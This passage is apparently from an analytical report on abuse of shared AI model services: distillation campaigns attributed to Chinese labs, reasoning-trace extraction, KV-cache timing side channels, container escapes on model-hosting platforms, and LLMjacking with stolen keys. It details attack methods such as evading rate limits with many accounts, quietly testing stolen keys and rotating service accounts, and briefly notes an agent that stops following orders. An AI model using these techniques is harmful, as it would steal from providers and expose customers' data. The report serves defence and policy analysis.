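| Three laboratories, February report | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | unknown |
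| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 | 860 |
| Zhipu's reasoning pipeline, ten days | 770,000 | 273 | 2,800 | 280 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 13 |
| OpenAI's case, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 2 |

These are averages, and some accounts surely sent far more prompts than others. Even so, a limit low enough to block an account sending two prompts a day, or 26, would make the service useless to everyone.

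As with ChatPRD's free trials, an operator can make up for a lower limit by opening more accounts, at little extra cost. An exchange with 2,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, at $4 and $20 per million, would cost about 11 cents. Each account's 670 exchanges would then cost $72, well below the $500 monthly cap on Anthropic's smallest account tier, and the whole campaign would cost about $1.7 million. If a fake account costs $2, doubling the number of accounts to offset a halved limit adds $48,000, or about 3%. An operator using stolen cards or keys may not pay the $1.7 million at all.

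Banning accounts one at a time has the same weakness. Anthropic found a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each account Anthropic banned. When Anthropic removed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

### Limits on payment sources, customers and clusters

A limit is much more effective when it applies to something the attacker can't multiply as easily as accounts. The next table considers a campaign that needs 16 million exchanges and has 24,000 accounts. The limit of 1,000 exchanges a day and the numbers of cards, people and clusters are invented.

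| The limit applies to each | How many the campaign has | Most it can collect in a day | Time for 16 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account | 24,000 | 24 million | 16 hours |
| Payment card, shared by 20 accounts | 1,200 | 1.2 million | 13 days |
| Verified person | 100 | 100,000 | 160 days |
| Detected cluster of accounts | 5 | 5,000 | almost 9 years |

Shared payment methods helped expose DeepSeek's accounts in February, but Alibaba's accounts used virtual cards. If an operator can get a new card number for each account, a limit per card is no better than a limit per account.

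Verification makes each extra identity harder to get, because the operator has to recruit someone or forge documents. It doesn't help against a stolen API key, whose owner has already passed the check. A real provider would need to give verified businesses far more than 1,000 exchanges a day, and a front company could then ask for the same allowance.

Cluster limits are worth having, but their effectiveness depends almost entirely on how many of the accounts the provider detects. The cluster figure in the table assumes that it has found all of them. If it finds and completely blocks 90%, the remaining 2,400 accounts can still collect 2.4 million exchanges a day under the per-account limit and finish the campaign in a week.

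### Detection and its cost to honest users

A single distillation prompt can look harmless. One of Anthropic's examples asks for an expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which many customers want. Repetition can reveal the distillation, as when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all on one narrow skill. Anthropic uses classifiers (models that sort requests into types) to detect these patterns, and metadata to find accounts with a common operator. DeepSeek's accounts, for instance, had synchronised timing. The US agencies also advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum and for subscriptions with the throughput of a large business.

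OpenAI looks for users who score a model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate a lot of synthetic data, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*. Honest customers do some of these things too. Researchers score responses to compare models, and OpenAI itself offers business customers tools for distillation, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

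False alarms add up quickly because most accounts are honest. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 20,000 of them in a campaign, and its detector catches 95% of the campaign accounts but wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones. It flags 19,000 campaign accounts and 49,900 honest ones, so 72% of the flagged accounts are honest. That's a strong reason to look for several independent links between accounts before banning them. OpenAI now removes whole networks at once, and its bans reach thousands or tens of thousands of accounts in a week, according to 新智元. Proxy networks mix distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, so some people who only wanted access to the model will also lose it.

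Identity checks can resolve some of these cases. Anthropic may require verification when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that operators of fake accounts exploited most often. Students and small firms therefore face extra paperwork, and anyone who can't or won't provide acceptable documents may lose access.

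Companies can also share what they know. An operator blocked by one provider can move to another, and the agencies found that some campaigns switched routes automatically. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities, and OpenAI shared details of its July case with groups including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The same weakness affected other companies' models, so a warning from one company could help several fix it. However, sharing may pass customer information between competitors, and someone wrongly flagged on one service could be flagged on others.

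The agencies recommend subtly altering answers for suspected distillers to make the stolen data less useful. But a researcher flagged by mistake would also get worse answers and might never find out why. The companies this is meant to stop may notice sooner, since the agencies say they already test the quality of the data they collect to detect countermeasures.

### Protecting the reasoning itself

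A provider can instead make each exchange less useful for training. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before responding. For new API accounts, Anthropic also stops callers from changing the messages, instructions or tools that precede a piece of protected reasoning, which is a common way to get the model to reveal it. OpenAI describes similar layers of defence in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November. Its API discards the protected reasoning if a caller edits an earlier message, and classifiers check the data the model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning.

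In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The lower rate may still be enough for a persistent attacker, who needs only a few techniques that work. If each of 12,000 different attempts had a 0.2% chance of success, about 24 would succeed, and the attacker could reuse those until the provider noticed.

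O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them. A developer may first notice from an autonomous agent's reasoning that it has stopped following orders, perhaps in time to prevent a destructive action. O'Shei concedes that traces aren't always reliable, but a summary can leave out the step that would have alarmed someone.

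### Transcripts from other people's conversations

Some laboratories obtained a model's answers without sending the prompts themselves. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which the sellers had recorded while passing requests through third-party applications or routing services. Limits on the endpoint can't stop such a sale, because the provider has already answered the requests and charged somebody for them, and the buyer may never have had an account.

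MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's own, so Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect training data. Real people use such a service for varied tasks, so its traffic lacks the repetition that reveals a list of generated prompts.

Moonshot and DeepSeek obtained real traffic from their own customers. People who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model received answers from Claude, and Moonshot kept at least part of the exchanges. DeepSeek selected some users of coding tools and relayed their requests to Claude in the same way. Xiaomi saved its users' sessions and later replayed them through Claude. It had extended a free trial of its model, and most of the replayed traffic began as the trial was ending.

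These users bore part of the harm. One request relayed by DeepSeek exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. An engineer using Kimi revealed internal code and credentials from several major Chinese companies. Xiaomi's traffic contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users. All of this data reached Anthropic, a company the users had not chosen to deal with, and its investigators could read enough to describe it.

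A provider can act against resellers, and it can make recorded conversations less valuable by hiding the model's reasoning. It can't recover transcripts that someone has already copied.

### Who was responsible

Proxies hide who is behind a request, so the companies had to infer it. In February Anthropic attributed requests using IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases other companies that had seen the same actors confirmed its findings. It used the metadata to trace requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and also matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic matched its product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

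Matches to named staff make it hard to believe that these laboratories were uninvolved. They are much better evidence than a shared internet address, because many customers use the same proxy. The exact counts are less certain, since some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Outsiders can't check the matches or the counts, because Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records. OpenAI disclosed less. It linked a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, said it was unclear whether all the activity was related, and declined to give CyberScoop more information "for security reasons".

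The government advisory adds official support, but some of its details are odd. The agencies say that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by distilling several models between late 2024 and mid-2025. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among those models, but these came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. Later versions of V3 might explain part of this, but the dates don't fit as written. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download.

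Beijing rejected the agencies' claims, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (2026). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the state-owned Global Times published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) in June. Tian Feng, the expert quoted in that article, called the accusations a product of "technological hegemony anxiety" and described distillation as a widely used technique. He formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. The argument about motives has some merit, since Anthropic presented its February findings as support for export controls on chips, but it doesn't rebut the evidence about accounts and staff.

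### Ordinary practice or abuse

Distillation is common, as Tian says. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert notes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models owe a large part of their training to Chinese open models, and that the Olmo models he worked on at the Allen Institute for AI drew on both open and closed models. When asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Elon Musk answered "Partly." Providers' terms generally forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, but Lambert says companies have rarely enforced those terms.

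Tracing one model's influence on another can also be difficult. A developer might use GPT to produce training examples for a small model that converts PDFs to text, run that model over a huge collection of documents, and train a third model from scratch on the resulting text. It is hard to say whether the third model is a distillation of GPT.

Lambert accepts that some Chinese laboratories have abused APIs, but wants people to call this jailbreaking or abuse rather than distillation. He fears that laws against "distillation" would make open Chinese models legally risky in the United States, which would hurt academics and small companies that depend on them. LawAI likewise argues that policy should address illegitimate access. Anthropic also calls distillation itself legitimate and objects to covert, unauthorised campaigns, so the disagreement is mostly about the name and how legislators might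 use it. The narrower description is more useful for protecting an endpoint, because a provider can look for false identities, stolen keys and attempts to extract hidden reasoning, but can't see what a customer later does with an answer.

### How much the copying helped

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development and say it greatly shortens the work and reduces its cost. They infer its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence because a company can collect a lot of data and gain little from it. The direct test would be to train the same model with and without the American models' outputs, but only the accused companies could do that.

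Early research gave reasons to doubt that this kind of copying works well. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, presented in 2024, describes an experiment in which increasing the imitation data from 25 million to 150 million tokens brought essentially no improvement in a 13-billion-parameter model. But that work predates the current interest in reasoning traces. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert says he thinks traces help most when developers use them during fine-tuning to start off reasoning behaviour. He was unimpressed by the evidence that DeepSeek and others had used Claude for reinforcement learning, because there were very few samples. That criticism was fair for the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in February, but the September figure is about 80 times as large.

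Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gave no figures for those gains. The research also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contained little on those subjects, and the original model's safeguards do not carry over. OpenAI's experiment compared traces with summaries, so it supports hiding the traces but does not show how much a student model gains over one that had no American data.

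Kevin Xu, a writer on technology and China, predicts in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that losing distillation would be a modest, temporary setback for Chinese labs. Xu expects it to be worst for independent labs and milder for large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance, which have valuable data of their own. Xu has also suggested that American companies might benefit from letting some distillation continue, since labs that rely on copying may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead.

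## What one customer can learn about another on a shared service

The serving software on a shared endpoint often saves time by reusing part of its work on one prompt for the next, which may come from a different customer. Gu, Li and colleagues found in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) that seven providers, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, reused work across all their customers on at least one model in autumn 2024. Anyone with an account could, in principle, time the answers to check whether somebody else had recently sent a particular text.

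### Why a repeated opening is faster

A model must process the whole prompt before producing the first token of its answer. For each token it computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. In chat models these depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts begin with the same 3,000 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are the same however the prompts continue. A server that has stored them in its key-value (KV) cache can start work at token 3,001, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner. This is called prompt caching, and it works only if the prompts match from the first token.

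The savings can be large because chat programs resend the entire conversation with every message. Cloudflare's *Powering the agents* explains that usually only a few lines are new.

### Detecting a shared cache

Gu and colleagues tested each provider with two accounts, one playing the victim and one the attacker:

1. The victim sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, between 1 and 25 times.
2. The attacker sends a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and measures the time to the first token.
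3. For comparison, the team also times new random prompts that nobody has sent before.
4. They repeat this with new letters until they have 250 times of each kind.

If the accounts don't share a cache, the two sets of times should be similar. Individual times vary a lot because of network delays and other customers' traffic. In this invented example, a stored opening usually gets a faster response, but the two distributions overlap.

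| Response time | Opening not stored | Opening stored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 60 ms | 10% | 40% |
| 60 to 100 ms | 40% | 40% |
| Over 100 ms | 50% | 20% |

Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that someone has sent the text, and the response takes 50 ms. A response that fast is four times as likely if the text is stored than if it isn't, but that only raises the probability from 1% to about 4%.

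Many measurements give a much clearer answer. The researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap, D, between the proportions of the two groups that have finished by any given time. Here 40% of one group and 10% of the other finish within 60 ms, so D is 0.3. With n measurements in each group, the probability of seeing a gap this large in the expected direction by chance is roughly

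p ≈ e^(−nD²)

With 20 measurements per group, p is about 17%, which proves nothing. With 250, it is about 2 in 10 billion.

Gu and colleagues required a p-value below 1 in 100 million before reporting caching. They made this threshold up to six times stricter when they ran several tests on the same service, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. A test with 25 victim requests per sample cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat models.

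"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" reports caching at 8 of the 17 providers tested, 7 of which shared a cache among all customers. OpenAI's shared cache was on an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. Its chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared a cache only within each customer organisation. That matched both companies' documentation, which is good evidence that the test works. A negative result is less reliable, because the test found no difference in response times for DeepSeek's API even though the API reported that it was using a cache.

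### What a fast response reveals

A fast response suggests that someone recently sent a prompt with the same opening. It doesn't reveal who sent the prompt, how it continued or what the model answered. The attacker also needs to have the text already. Detection worked well for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more, but fell to chance as they got shorter. Someone with a copy of a confidential report might therefore find out that another customer had pasted it into a model, but a one-line medical question would be very hard to detect.

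An attacker also can't repeat the measurement as the researchers did, using new random letters each time. An attacker who asks about a particular document stores it in the cache, so later attempts may be fast for that reason alone. A single measurement can still be enough on some services. For example, Replicate's API reported its processing times, which separated cached from new prompts almost perfectly.

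Recovering an unknown prompt one token at a time is much harder. Gu and colleagues tried and failed, because they couldn't reliably detect one extra matching token and a single wrong guess makes every later guess useless. An earlier simulated attack succeeded, but it needed more than 200 measurements per token and cleared the cache between them.

A more practical attack starts with a list of likely prompts. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes one such attack, PROMPTPEEK. The easiest target would probably be a standard form with a name near the top and a long fixed text below. The whole form matches if the attacker guesses the right name, but otherwise only the few words before the name match.

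Caching can also expose the provider's secrets. OpenAI's embedding model responded faster when two prompts had the same opening but different endings, which is possible only if each token depends solely on earlier ones. OpenAI had not published this basic feature of the model's architecture.

### A gateway that undid the fix

Gu and colleagues notified the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper came out. A year later, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks and found no cache sharing between accounts that called the providers directly. Fireworks had shared its cache among all customers in 2024.

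Sharing reappeared when the same requests went through the gateway OpenRouter. OpenRouter uses its own credentials with each provider, so all its customers look like a single organisation to the provider. On Groq, every request from the attacker's account reused work from the victim's. On OpenAI, 4.8% did, and on Fireworks the difference in timing was clear. Groq and OpenAI include the number of cached tokens in their responses, so the attacker didn't need to measure time on either.

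Customers who gave OpenRouter their own provider keys got separate caches again, but lost some of the gateway's convenience and price benefits. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code, but did not respond after being invited to view it.

### When the server returned other customers' text

Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, a fault at Cloudflare caused its endpoint for the model GLM-5.3 to include text from other customers' requests in 155 responses, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026).

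The endpoint accepted prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the KV cache on the processors that read them had room for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew about the mismatch and expected SGLang, its open-source serving software, to reject prompts that were too long. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) explains that the mismatch instead triggered a bug that exposed parts of the cache across requests. Serving software normally overwrites this memory without clearing it first, so text from earlier requests can remain there. All 155 responses were to prompts above the cache's limit, and the person sending such a prompt didn't have to guess anything.

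### Platforms that run customers' own models

Some platforms let customers upload models as well as use them. A model file can contain code, and files in pickle, a common Python format, can run that code as soon as a server loads them. Anyone who can upload a model may therefore be able to run code on the provider's machines, and the damage depends on how well the provider separates its customers. Wiz, a cloud security company, broke through that separation on three platforms in research it published in 2024. All three ran customers' code in containers managed by Kubernetes, software that runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster.

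Wiz uploaded an altered copy of the GPT-2 model to Hugging Face. The platform scans for dangerous pickle files but ran even those it flagged. Wiz's container could reach the cloud's credential lookup address, which Wiz used to take over the underlying machine's cloud role and read secrets in the cluster. The container had more outbound network access than it needed. In a separate Hugging Face service for hosting applications, Wiz could also overwrite other customers' software in a shared internal store.

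On Replicate, a customer's container shared a network with a trusted program that collected requests from a central queue serving many customers. The program had already logged in to the queue over an unencrypted connection. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how the team inserted commands into that connection without the password. Using a second account of its own as the victim, Wiz read a prompt and its answer and showed that it could change the answer.

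Replicate's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* says that the company had known it needed to encrypt this traffic but had put off the work because it thought the containers' networks were separate. Replicate removed the risky network privileges within a day of speaking to Wiz and later encrypted the traffic.

SAP AI Core restricted its containers' network access but exempted user ID 1337, which customers could choose. Wiz's report *SAPwned* describes how this exposed internal services that required no login. One of them let Wiz install software with full control of the cluster, and Wiz could then read customers' private files and their credentials for other cloud services. SAP's first fix took three weeks, but Wiz soon got around it. The final fixes came in May 2024, almost four months after Wiz first reported the problem.

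*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes an attack that broke out of the containers instead of going around them as those attacks did. The researchers exploited a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors. The toolkit checked that a set of file paths stayed inside the container, then connected them one at a time. Connecting the first path could change where the second led, which gave the container access to the host machine's files. On Replicate, the researchers found the password to the same kind of request queue. On DigitalOcean, they found credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, which gave access to customers' models, source code and secrets.

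In 2026, Unit 42 found a way to replace another customer's model on Google's Vertex AI. Google's upload software put each model in a storage folder with a predictable name, without checking who owned the folder. An attacker could create the folder first and wait for the victim's upload. They had about 2.5 seconds to swap the file before Google's service read it. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a program that made the swap in 1.4 seconds.

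When the victim deployed the model, the attacker's code ran and stole a credential. The credential gave access to other models in the same Google-managed project, including one complete set of weights, and to the names of the victim's database tables. Google completed its fix in April. In February, it had patched another predictable-name flaw in Vertex AI that also let one customer run code in another's environment (The Hacker News, 2026).

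### What separation costs

Giving each customer a separate cache stops the timing attack between customers. Gu and colleagues expected this to keep most of the speed benefit of caching, because different people rarely send the same long text. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) cites evidence from real traffic that up to 30% of reuse is between different users, so the loss of speed could be significant on some services. Giving each organisation its own cache is a compromise that loses less speed. A shop's chatbot could still reuse its system prompt for every visitor, although the visitors would share a cache with each other.

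A provider could instead keep one cache and delay fast responses to make them look slow. Customers would lose the speed, but the provider would still save processor time. It would also have to hide the number of cached tokens and stop giving discounts for them, since either would reveal a match. OpenAI's discount is 90% on its recent GPT-5 models, according to Fahey. *Mirage* (2026) proposes disguising the timing only when a pattern of requests looks like probing, so ordinary customers would keep the faster responses, but the defence would not cover probing it fails to recognise.

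Containers on the same machine share its operating system. Ben-Sasson and Riancho advise providers not to rely on containers alone and to add virtual machines, which each run their own operating system, or a tool such as gVisor that provides stronger isolation. Virtual machines use more memory and take longer to start than containers, and they aren't a complete defence. Microsoft's Azure Container Instances gave each customer a separate virtual machine, but Unit 42 still found a way for one customer to attack another.

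Dedicated hardware removes the shared processor and its cache, but the customer pays for idle time. At the same hourly price, a customer who uses a machine 10% of the time pays ten times as much per token as one on a machine that is always busy. Customers may still share a network. According to the networking vendor Hedgehog, the research firm SemiAnalysis found a cloud provider whose misconfigured network keys let one customer see 532 machine names and endpoints. Hardware that protects data in use also has limits. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that an intruder who ran code through its serving software could have observed requests even in confidential mode.

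A rate limit can't replace separation between customers on a platform that runs their code, because one uploaded model may be enough for an attack. Praetorian, a security company, reached an unnamed provider's internal services and databases from a self-registered trial account.

Against the timing attack, a limit can partly make up for a shared cache by restricting the number of guesses:

guesses ≤ requests per minute × minutes the text stays stored × number of accounts

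At 60 requests a minute, an attacker with one account can test 300 names on a form that stays in the cache for five minutes. Testing 10,000 names in that time would take 34 accounts, far fewer than the distillation campaigns used. At the error rate in the earlier table, about 30 of every 300 wrong guesses would get a fast response and look like matches. An attacker who already has the exact text and only wants to know whether someone else has sent it needs just one request, which any usable rate limit would allow.

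## Stolen keys and the resale of model access

A resale service called Jet Night offers unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month. Google believes Jet Night runs on stolen keys and estimates that the service passed almost $1 million in model costs to one victim.

LLMjacking is the use of someone else's paid or self-hosted model access without permission. Sysdig, a cloud security company, introduced the term in May 2024 after catching attackers using stolen cloud credentials to reach Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that offers models from several companies. The name follows cryptojacking, in which attackers mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking from now on.

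### The Jet Night figures

*The Rise of LLMJacking*, which Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote with Mandiant and published on 2 November 2026, is the source of two widely repeated numbers: the bill of almost $1 million, and the more than 500,000 calls that one attack made in less than eight hours, or about 17 a second. Together, these numbers probably don't mean that a company lost $1 million in a working day.

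*Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) links both the bill and the calls to the service Jet Night, and *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) also links the calls to it. Sugue gives the bill and the calls as separate examples. None of the three says that the bill came from those eight hours.

If it did, each call would have cost about $2. At the prices assumed earlier, $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, $2 buys 250,000 tokens of input and 50,000 of output. A coding agent might occasionally send a request that large, but it would be surprising if the average call were that size. Unit 42 says that resale services can make tens of millions of calls a day and run up hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, or at most about 10 cents a call. At 10 cents each, 500,000 calls would cost $50,000.

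Google's wording also suggests a slower loss. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Google as saying that the worst charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day and that totals at some organisations reached $1 million "before access was revoked". If any victim had lost $1 million in eight hours, Google would surely have given that as the daily figure. At $100,000 a day, losing $1 million takes ten days.

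The subscription price makes sense only if the seller isn't paying for the tokens. At the assumed prices, $60 buys 3 million output tokens. A subscriber who ran Claude Opus 5.5 as fast as Anthropic's smallest account tier allows would spend $60 in under four minutes. A thief can still profit from offering unlimited use, while the victim loses far more than the service earns. If one victim's key served 500 subscribers for a month, Jet Night would collect $30,000 and the victim could owe $1 million.

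### How attackers get the keys

Exposed or stolen cloud credentials were the most common way into the accounts Google investigated. These credentials included API keys, the keys of service accounts (cloud identities for software) and active login sessions. One group collected companies' keys from public code on GitHub. Another, which Google tracks as UNC6993, ran a fake portal for joining a group of AI users and persuaded people to paste in a session credential from the real service. The attackers could then use that credential to get in without a password or a second login step.

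In Sysdig's original case, the attackers broke into a server running an old, vulnerable version of Laravel, a web framework, and found the cloud credentials there. Unit 42 reports that attackers also steal credentials through phishing, password-stealing malware and poisoned packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. When a developer installs one of these packages, it steals credentials from the machine and infects whatever software the developer publishes next. Unit 42 thinks two campaigns of this kind, Shai-Hulud and Miasma, stole enough credentials to supply resale services for years.

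Some ways of getting access take less work. An attacker who breaks into a gateway can steal all the keys it holds. Some Google Cloud keys were safe to publish when their owners did so, but later gained access to Gemini. The silver.inc marketplace sold access to servers that required no key.

### Testing a key without being noticed

Attackers test a stolen key before using or selling it, because it may have expired or may not give access to a model. In 2024 Sysdig saw attackers ask Claude for an answer of −1 tokens, an impossible length. AWS returned an "access denied" error if the credentials had no access to the model, and an error about the length if they did. This let the attackers check for access without generating any text. Their script could check credentials for ten AI services.

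Newer tests use valid requests. The group that collected keys from GitHub asked for a single token of output, and the victim's detection tools missed it. In October 2026 Datadog, a monitoring company, described a more thorough procedure on AWS, which O RLY CYBER (2026), a security news account on Mastodon, summarised:

1. The program asks AWS which identity the key belongs to, which confirms that the key still works.
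2. It lists the models available in several regions.
3. It sends a short "ping" prompt to a model and limits the answer to four tokens.
4. Some programs also look up the account's billing credits to estimate how much the key is worth.

Four output tokens cost less than a hundredth of a cent at $20 per million. The victim pays either way, so the attacker keeps the request this small to avoid attention, since it won't trigger a spending alert.

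The change from impossible to valid requests also defeats some older detection rules. The rule Sysdig published in 2024 looks for the error that the −1 request produces, but a successful four-token request produces no error. The rule also looks for the Bedrock operation InvokeModel, so it misses Converse, a newer operation that AWS logs under a different name and that attackers began using within 30 days of its release. Watching for very short answers, as Google recommends, works better, though some legitimate programs also ask for one-word answers. Such a request is much stronger evidence when it comes from an unfamiliar address just after someone has listed the models in several regions.

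### Pooling and selling access

Many thieves pass working keys to services that resell model access, which Google calls "LLM Mixers" and Unit 42 calls transfer stations. Many of these services run on a few open-source programs, such as new-api and one-api, which sit between the subscribers and the model providers. For each request, the program picks a real credential from a pool, forwards the prompt, returns the answer and charges the subscriber. The subscriber never sees the stolen key, and the requests reach the provider from the reseller's server.

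In some of the cases Unit 42 handled, attackers connected an exposed credential to a resale service within minutes. Owners who revoke the key the same afternoon may therefore already have a large bill. Losing one key has little effect on the reseller. If a service has 200 equally useful keys and ten are revoked each day, it loses 5% of its capacity daily and needs ten new keys a day to replace them.

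Many of the advertisements appear on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao, where buyers pay anonymously for credits that the seller issues. One offered Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for ¥32.9. Many buyers are developers who want cheaper access. The distillation campaigns used similar proxies. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) found a student at a Russian university using stolen access to Claude for a degree project while Amazon was restricting its services in Russia. About 95% of the prompts Sysdig recorded were role-playing conversations, mostly sexual. Long conversations like these are expensive because chat programs resend the whole conversation with each message.

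Buyers also take risks. Unit 42 warns that a resale service may send their prompts to a worse model than the one they paid for, or search their sessions for sensitive data. A developer who pastes code containing a key into such a service could have that key stolen.

### What the loss figures measure

The best-known figures for LLMjacking mix calculations with real bills.

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
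| --- | --- | --- |
| Sysdig, May 2024 | $46,080 a day | Calculation from the account's limits |
| Sysdig, September 2024 | Over $100,000 a day | Estimate for a more expensive model |
| Google, November 2026 | Over $100,000 in one day | Charges in the worst incidents |
| Google, November 2026 | Almost $1 million | One victim's costs through Jet Night |
| Unit 42 | Nearly $1 million | Charges before discovery and containment |

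Sysdig's first figure is the loss bound from the introduction, applied to Claude 2 on Bedrock. The default limit was 500,000 tokens a minute in each region. Sysdig took the average of the input and output prices, $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, and assumed that the attacker would use four regions at once:

500 × $0.016 × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

No victim paid this amount. The average price is also based on equal amounts of input and output, but role-playing conversations contain much more input. If 90% of the tokens were input, the same calculation would give about $27,600. The original figure is useful as a ceiling for that model and those limits, but not as an estimate of what a typical theft costs.

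The 2026 figures are better evidence because they come from incidents that Google and Unit 42 investigated. But companies call in incident responders for serious cases, so these incidents are unlikely to include a firm that lost $300 and replaced its key. Neither Google nor Unit 42 gives a typical loss or the number of victims. The published charges may differ from what the victims finally paid. Unit 42 says that victims have very little recourse to recover the money, but gives no figures for refunds. Unit 42's parent company and Sysdig sell security products, and Google sells both security services and model access, so all three have a commercial reason to publicise the largest cases. The figures show that a six-figure loss in a day is possible, but they can't be used to estimate how often one happens.

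### Four limits on the same theft

Suppose a thief uses a stolen key to run up charges at a steady $100,000 a day, or about $4,170 an hour. This isn't an extreme rate for a large account, since the limits on Anthropic's Scale tier allow slightly more at the assumed prices. The owner normally spends $600 a day. The table compares four arrangements, all with invented settings.

| Arrangement | When the thief has to stop | Loss |
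| --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | The owner reads the bill after 30 days | $3 million |
| Alert at $2,000, with billing data 12 hours late | Staff revoke the key four hours after the alert | About $69,000 |
| Daily cap of $2,000 | 29 minutes into each day, until the owner replaces the key | Up to $2,000 a day |
| Credential that expires after an hour | At expiry | Up to about $4,170 |

The alert saves the owner over $2.9 million compared with waiting for the bill, but the thief still spends more than 30 times the alert threshold. Most of the loss comes from the late billing data. If the data were current and staff still took four hours to respond, the loss would be under $19,000. If staff responded instantly to the late data, the owner would still lose $52,000.

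The same delay can affect a daily cap. If the provider checks each request against an up-to-date total, the loss stops at $2,000. If the cap is instead a script that switches off access when the billing data pass $2,000, and the data are 12 hours late, the thief can still spend $52,000. An owner needs to know which kind of cap a provider offers.

Because the cap resets every morning, a thief who goes unnoticed for 30 days could use up to $60,000 of model access, although the owner would probably notice the product failing half an hour into each day. A lower cap reduces the loss but makes a busy day more likely to stop the service. With normal spending of $600 a day, a cap of $2,000 allows for a day more than three times as busy as usual. A company expecting a product launch would have to raise the cap in advance.

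Unit 42 recommends replacing long-lasting keys with short-lived credentials. These work especially well against theft from public code, because the credential has probably expired by the time anyone finds it. They do less against an attacker who is still inside the machine that receives the replacements and can take the next one. UNC6993's fake portal shows that people can also hand over a fresh credential. Even so, a resale service is much less reliable if it has to steal the same victim's credential again every hour.

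Short-lived credentials work well with a spending cap. In the example, an attacker with one stolen credential could spend at most $2,000 and would have to steal another to spend anything the next day.

### When the thief can change the limits

All four calculations assume that the stolen identity can only call the model. 三村 (2026), in *AWSの漏洩したアクセスキーを悪用しAmazon Bedrockを不正利用 AIモデル料金を被害者負担にする「LLMjacking」*, reports a worse case, investigated by the security company Fortinet, in which an attacker ran paid Bedrock models with a long-lived AWS key that had full administrator rights. An attacker with such permissions can raise or remove a cap.

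An attacker can also get round a spending cap by creating new identities, if the cap applies to each key or service account separately. Twenty new service accounts, each with a daily cap of $2,000, can together spend $40,000 a day. One attacker in Google's investigations repeatedly created service accounts and deleted them soon afterwards, a method Google calls "burn and rotate", while watching the victim's billing page to track the cost. The owner then has to find every key and account the attacker has created. Google's investigators also found that attackers had set up hidden accounts and added login keys for servers.

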